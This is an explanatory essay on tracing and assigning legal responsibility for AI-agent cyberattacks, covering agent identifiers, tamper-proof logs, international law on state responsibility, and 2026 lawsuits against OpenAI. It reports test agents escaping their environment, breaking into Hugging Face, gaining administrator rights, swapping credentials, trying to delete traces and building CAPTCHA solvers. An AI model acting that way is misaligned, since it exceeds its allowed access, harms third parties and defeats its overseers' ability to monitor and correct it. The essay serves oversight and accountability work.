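An agent identifier would let a website recognise which agent it is dealing with. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers and activity logs as ways to make agents easier to oversee. The company that runs the agent could add a digitally signed code to every request, and the website could check the signature to see which company issued it. The website wouldn't need the operator's name, because the company could look up the account if the police had a legal reason to ask.

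The code has to lead to an operator, because a name for the agent alone would be of little use. Csernatoni and Pawlak of the Carnegie Endowment reported in July 2026 that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 operators, an average of 88 agents per operator. One person could therefore be behind dozens of agents that seem to agree independently. An investigator who knew only that two agents had different names would have almost no evidence of whether they had different operators.

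The cases from 2026 suggest that identifiers would work well for accidents and badly for deliberate attacks:

| Case | Would an identifier have helped? | Would the agents' logs have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Yes, if Anthropic's systems had added it automatically | Yes, if Anthropic had checked them sooner |
| Hugging Face | Perhaps not, since the agents worked through an outside machine that could have dropped it | Yes, they established OpenAI's role |
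| Taiwan | No, the hackers could have left it out | Partly: Dream recovered many files, but they identified neither the model nor the hackers |
| exploit_agent | No, for the same reason | Only if investigators could obtain them |

Anyone who runs open-source agent software on a private machine can delete the code that adds the identifier. A hacker with a stolen API key could keep the identifier, which would then point to the key's owner.

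Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. To sign up for accounts, OpenAI's agents tried to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep automated visitors out. If such programs work, an agent without an identifier can pass for a human visitor.

Even when a system is known to be an AI agent, a missing identifier would be weak evidence that it is malicious. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is malicious, that no malicious agent carries an identifier and that 90% of honest ones do. Out of 1,000 agents, about 101 would have no identifier, and about 100 of those would be honest. The chance that an unidentified agent is malicious would be about 1%. It would rise to about 9% if 99% of honest agents carried identifiers, so a missing identifier becomes stronger evidence as adoption grows.

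### Logs that can settle the question

Action logs record what an agent did, when it did it and which model it was using. Dubach recommends timestamping a model's actions, tool use, log-ins and network connections with a single clock, so that investigators can put events from different systems in order. He also wants each company involved in an incident to keep logs that would let the others reconstruct what happened.

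The OpenAI case shows some limits of logs. Many of the company's tests used one shared credential for an internal service, so the credential alone could not show which agent had done what. The CIA had the same difficulty with shared administrator passwords before the Vault 7 leak. OpenAI stopped giving new tests the shared credential in early July, after agents had misused it. A separate credential for each agent would let investigators follow that agent through the records, unless agents exchanged credentials, as OpenAI's did.

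Logs also have to be kept where the agents can't tamper with them. The OpenAI agents gained administrator rights on parts of the company's own network and tried to delete traces elsewhere. A company can reduce this risk by sending each log entry straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones.

Somebody also has to act on what the logs show. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity that they traced to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Dubach suggests that companies prepare and test a way to contact outsiders whom their agents may have harmed. This would take little effort, and it might have shortened the Philadelphia police's two-month wait.

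A legal duty to keep such logs would mostly affect companies that run agents openly and customers of hosted services. Their accidents, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, are worth tracing. Criminals and spies who run their own models would ignore the duty or falsify the records. Some might keep logs anyway, because agents need notes to coordinate long tasks, and investigators could find these logs if they seized the machine or the operator left it exposed.

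## From an identified source to legal responsibility

OpenAI's logs showed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company admitted it, but its legal responsibility is still in dispute. A court also has to consider what the company knew, which duty it broke and who was harmed. How much of this an accuser has to prove, and how firmly, depends on what the accuser wants to do.

### What each use of an attribution requires

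| Use | What the accuser has to show | How strong the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | The account broke the provider's rules | The provider decides |
| Public blame | Nothing fixed by law | No agreed standard |
| Sanctions | The target meets the criteria in the sanctions law | US: "reason to believe"; EU: a "sufficiently solid factual basis" |
| Civil claim | The defendant broke a legal duty and, usually, caused harm | Usually more likely than not in American courts |
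| Criminal conviction | The defendant committed the act with the required state of mind | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Countermeasures by a state | Another state is responsible for the act, and the act broke international law | No agreed standard, but a state that gets it wrong is itself breaking the law |

A provider can block an account without knowing who is behind it. If a thief is using a customer's API key, cancelling the key stops the thief and protects the customer, so the provider only has to be right about what the account is doing. Sanctions, however, have to name a person or organization, because a bank can't tell whose assets to freeze from a description like "a Russian-speaking operator".

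An investigator who is 80% sure who the culprit is has enough to prove identity in a civil claim, but not for a criminal conviction. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but if they convicted defendants who were each 80% likely to be guilty, about one in five of those convicted would be innocent.

When a country breaks international law, a state may take countermeasures to make it stop. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disabling the other country's servers. They have to be proportionate and can't involve force. A government doesn't need to prove anything to expel diplomats, because that is legal even if the other country has done nothing wrong.

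The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, can demand strong proof that a state was behind an attack. In 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Its main evidence that Iran had laid the mine was that other mines found in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Proof that an attacker used a certain company's model would be even weaker evidence of who was responsible, since far more people can obtain a model than an Iranian naval mine.

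### When a state answers for a contractor's agents

The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts treat much of their content as binding custom, although the articles aren't a treaty. A state is responsible if an act is legally its own and breaks one of its international obligations. Anything an army unit does with AI agents is an act of the state. Under Article 8, the conduct of private people also counts as the state's if they were in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.

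The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the ICJ decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras, a rebel force, and had helped to select their targets. The court held that this support did not make the Contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999, a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, which required only "overall control" of an organised armed group. The ICJ kept the effective control test in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

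Suppose a ministry does business with a hacking company like the one behind QTFY, and the company uses AI agents for a break-in.

| What the ministry did | Is the break-in the state's act under Article 8? |
|---|---|
| Told the company to break into a particular agency | Yes, because it gave an instruction |
| Approved each stage and could stop the agents | Yes, because it had effective control |
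| Paid for the agents and trained the staff, but left the operations to the company | Probably not |
| Bought files that the company had already stolen | No, unless it had ordered the theft |

An agent isn't a legal person, so its actions count as the company's. Attribution is harder when agents go further than anyone intended. A ministry might order the theft of files from one agency, and the agents might spread to a hospital and shut down its computers. The Commission's commentary attributes conduct to a state if it was an integral part of an operation the state directed or controlled, but not if it was only incidentally connected with the operation and escaped the state's control. The ministry could therefore argue that the damage to the hospital was not its act. That argument ought to carry less weight now that AI companies have documented many cases of agents exceeding their instructions,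 but no international court has ruled on it.

Investigators will rarely find proof of instructions or control on a victim's machines. They need contracts, messages assigning targets, or records of who could start and stop the agents. The leaked papers of Russia's Social Design Agency, which describe presidential officials directing operations and controlling budgets, are close to the right kind of evidence. WithSecure's high-confidence finding that GREYVIBE's activities align with Russian interests would not be nearly enough.

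Each extra step also adds uncertainty. If investigators are 90% sure that a company ran the agents, and 60% sure that, if it did, a ministry told it to, they should be only 54% sure that the state is responsible.

Even then, the act has to break a rule of international law. International law doesn't clearly prohibit spying, so a state could be behind a theft of government files without giving the victim a right to take countermeasures. A state can also break the law by supporting a group it doesn't control. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming and training the Contras. A government that supplied rebels with a model built for sabotage could similarly be breaking the law.

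### When a state hosts the attackers or the developer

A state may also be responsible for failing to prevent harm, even if nobody can say who caused it. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but it held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. A state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. Lawyers use the term "due diligence" for the resulting obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent this.

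A duty of due diligence would be useful in hacking cases, because tracing an attack to a server is much easier than identifying its sponsor. A victim could tell the host country's government which servers the agents were using and ask it to shut them down. A refusal would itself be evidence. But states disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace, and a UN expert group listed it among voluntary norms in 2015.

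A country where a company develops open-weight models is much further from the harm. Hackers can download a model and run it in another country, so the attack may never pass through the developer's territory, and publishing a general-purpose model does not in itself violate another state's rights. On this reading, China isn't responsible for every attack that uses DeepSeek's models, nor is the United States for every attack that uses Meta's. The case for state responsibility would be stronger if a government knew that a developer on its territory was helping a particular attacker and did nothing. To prove that, investigators would need evidence of what officials knew, such as a warning they had received.

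### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. Since OpenAI admits that its agents were responsible for the intrusion, the case is about whether the company should have prevented it and whether it misled the public.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims:

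- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but it removed their safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The state argues that anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet could be at risk.

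The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. It also relies on other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The state says some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

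California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to repay money that people lost and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The size of the fine would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers the same way, the total would be $5 billion. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a fine of either size.

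Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responding that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also said that the company has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, and accuses it of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

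The point about other laboratories helps OpenAI by suggesting that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it also suggests that the danger was well known, which supports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable. So does the alert on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff traced unusual activity to a test and let the test continue. The state would still have to show that the alert indicated the kind of danger that followed.

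The claim about misleading statements looks more conventional than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what its internal records show. To prove nuisance, California has to connect the agents' limited intrusion into five customer datasets with a danger to the general public. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for home interiors, but the companies had known about the hazard and the lead was already in the houses. California's case against OpenAI depends more on what future agents might do.

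The allegations are unproven, and no ruling had been reported by early December. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents and question staff under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. That could produce better evidence than OpenAI's voluntary reports.

### Private lawsuits and the defence that the AI did it

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had already sued OpenAI on 29 September, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law. That law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

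LASST relies on a California law in force since January 2026. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the law bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it. In LASST's case, the difficulty is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because OpenAI says it learned of the attack only afterwards.

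On 12 November four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the false tip to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, among other incidents. It relies on the same law as one of the attorney general's claims, but private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, normally have to show that they lost money or property themselves.

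A company whose systems the agents damaged could sue the laboratory for negligence. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the company would have to show that the laboratory failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this will get easier as such incidents become more common.

### Why a conviction is harder

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, asked lawyers whether the Act could apply to an AI company whose agents had broken into a system without being told to.

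Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, thinks a company could plead ignorance the first time, but not after the second or third incident. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports of the incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession.

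Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it assumes that someone at OpenAI knew about it, which prosecutors would have to prove. An employee who steals a password knows that it is stolen, but it's possible that nobody at OpenAI knew the agents were stealing one. Kajunju's argument is better, although knowing that agents sometimes break into systems isn't the same as knowing that they are breaking into a particular one. Just Security points out a similar problem with prosecuting a company for helping criminals. General-purpose models have so many lawful uses that it is hard to show that a developer intended the unlawful one.

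Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) sums up a federal appeals court ruling as meaning that an AI agent can't violate hacking law but the person using it might. Someone who deliberately tells an agent to attack is therefore in a far weaker legal position than a company that lost control of one. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the British law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in UK law, where the main hacking statute dates from 1990. It asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that causes such harm should be an offence. Prosecutors would then need evidence of how staff had tested and contained the system, rather than of what they knew about one attack.

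### If the weights were stolen

Suppose thieves copy a company's model and use it to attack a hospital. The hospital may never find the thieves, so it sues the company.

The argument for holding the developer liable is that only the developer could have protected the weights. If it pays nothing when others are harmed, it may spend too little on security. The developer also knows better than anyone what the model can do, so it can't easily say that criminal use was a surprise.

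The argument against holding developers liable for harm done with their stolen models is that the developer is a victim too, and that the thieves chose to attack. No company can be sure of keeping out a determined intelligence service. Fear of lawsuits might also lead companies to hide thefts, which would keep investigators from learning that a model had been stolen.

California's courts have dealt with a similar problem involving stolen vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the state's supreme court held that a driver who left her key in the ignition was not liable when a thief hit someone with the car. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, it upheld a verdict against people who had left a heavy truck overnight, with the key in it, in an area where theft was likely. A truck can do more damage than a car, and fewer thieves can drive one safely. By the same reasoning, a developer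 should guard a model that can run cyberattacks more carefully than one that writes advertisements.

A stricter approach would make developers pay however careful they were. American law already does this for some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for putting advanced AI in that category. Victims would then not have to prove what was wrong with a company's security. But the rule would treat careful and careless companies the same after a theft, and might make even useful models too expensive to develop. Liability for negligence seems a better fit for stolen weights, provided victims can obtain the company's security records.

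The victim would also have to prove that the attackers used the stolen model. If investigators recovered the attackers' weights, a lineage test could show this, and a recipient's mark might show whether the copy came from an approved customer instead.

### If the developer published them

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes a deliberate choice that it can't reverse, knowing that some users will remove the safeguards. Supporters of liability argue that the developer should therefore bear some of the cost of the resulting harm, particularly if its own tests showed that the model could carry out serious attacks.

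Their opponents reply that the attacker is to blame, and that published models have large benefits. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July intrusion after the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its work. Developers who had to pay for every crime committed with their models would probably stop publishing capable ones. Defenders would then lose access to them, while attackers would keep any copies they already had.

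The disagreement is largely about what would have happened if the model had not been released. If an attacker could have done the same damage with any of five other free models, publishing the sixth made little difference. The case for liability is much stronger if the model gave attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. A court would want to see the developer's pre-release tests and a comparison with the models available at the time.

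The victim first has to show which model the attacker used, and public reports name a model in only 41% of AI hacking incidents. California relaxed this requirement for a drug called DES, which harmed the daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy. The daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) the state's supreme court let them claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. That approach fits AI models badly because the manufacturers had sold essentially the same harmful drug, whereas AI models differ in what they can do and how well their safeguards work, and many published models may have contributed nothing to attacks.

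The EU has taken a middle course for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive compensates only people, not companies, so it would do little for a business whose network an AI agent had broken into.

### If somebody modified them

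The person who removes a model's safeguards and then uses it in an attack is the easiest to blame. California's ban on the autonomy defence covers anyone who modifies AI as well as those who develop or use it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when someone publishes a modified model that a stranger later misuses. If the modifier removed the model's refusals and advertised it to criminals, that person is much more directly connected to the harm than the original developer. But another modifier may have removed the refusals for security research, or accidentally weakened the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on medical texts. Holding everyone who changes a model responsible for everything it does would discourage a lot of harmless work.

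Lawmakers have tried to use the size of a modification to decide whether the original developer or the person who modified the model is responsible. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left the original developer with safety duties for versions that others had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat someone as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification took more than a third of the original's computing power. Both rules are easy to apply, but the size of a modification is a poor measure of danger, since removing a model's refusals often takes little money or computing power. For liability, it would make more sense to ask which change made the harm more likely and whether the person who made it could have known that it would.

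Investigators could compare the original and modified models on the same harmful requests to see how much the modification changed the responses. A lineage test would confirm that one model was derived from the other, and the site that hosted the modified version might identify the uploader's account. If investigators can't find the uploader, the victim is likely to sue the original developer, which has a known address and money, even when the modifier deserves more of the blame.

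### An independent attribution body

Having someone other than the accuser investigate can make an accusation more credible. *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a Microsoft-sponsored study by John Davis and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Technical and cyber policy experts from companies and universities would investigate major incidents with the victim's cooperation and publish their findings. Governments would not be members, so that no state could use the consortium against a rival.

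The consortium could get logs and malware from victims who invited it to investigate, and traffic records or account data from companies willing to share them. It could also test public models, such as the two in HonestAGI's accusation against Huawei. If Anthropic agreed, the consortium could inspect the company's records of alleged distillation in confidence, or compare numbat with the company's own model.

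METR and Redwood Research's six-day inquiry at OpenAI shows that this kind of access can work, but the researchers were there with the company's consent. A volunteer body couldn't seize an operator's machine, read a ministry's instructions to a contractor, or compel an unwilling provider to open its logs. Its findings would therefore be stronger on models and methods than on the state control that Article 8 requires.

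Governments would be reluctant to share secret evidence with such a body. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution. If governments withheld their best evidence, the consortium might fail to confirm a true accusation, and the accused state would present that as an acquittal.

Critics could also challenge its independence, because many of the companies with the best data are American, sell to governments and compete with the firms they would be judging. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust a group in which Anthropic and OpenAI assessed Alibaba. Rotating members, publishing dissenting opinions and excluding competitors from a case would help, though excluding competitors would also remove some of the people who know most about the models.

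*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), by the law professor Kristen Eichensehr, proposes a less ambitious remedy, which is for international law to require accusers to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check their claims. Her proposal needs no new institution, but governments would have to accept a requirement that Britain has said does not exist in international law. An independent body could start with cases that don't depend on secret intelligence, such as disputes over whether one model was derived from another, and build a public record of how often it was right.

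### A US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The two governments could use such a channel to obtain evidence that a volunteer body can't, because each has legal power over its own companies. If AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing could ask Washington whether an American laboratory was running a test. Washington could then question the laboratories and, if necessary, compel them to search their logs. China could do the same with DeepSeek or Alibaba.

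This would be most useful for accidents. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, a private question might have prevented the international crisis that Schneier feared in the reverse case. But OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until it compared findings with Hugging Face. A quick denial would have been sincere but wrong, so an early denial through the channel should be given little weight unless the company can show what it searched.

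The victim and the laboratories could check for a match without sharing all their records. The victim could send hashes of the stolen credentials, and the laboratories could compare them with hashes of credentials in their agents' files. If the credentials were long and random, the hashes would not reveal them. As in the Hugging Face case, a match would point to a connection, but only the laboratory's internal records could show whether its agents had carried out the attack.

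The channel is of little use when a government ordered the attack, because the accused government would control the evidence and have strong reason to withhold it. Asking could also warn its hackers, as a public accusation would.
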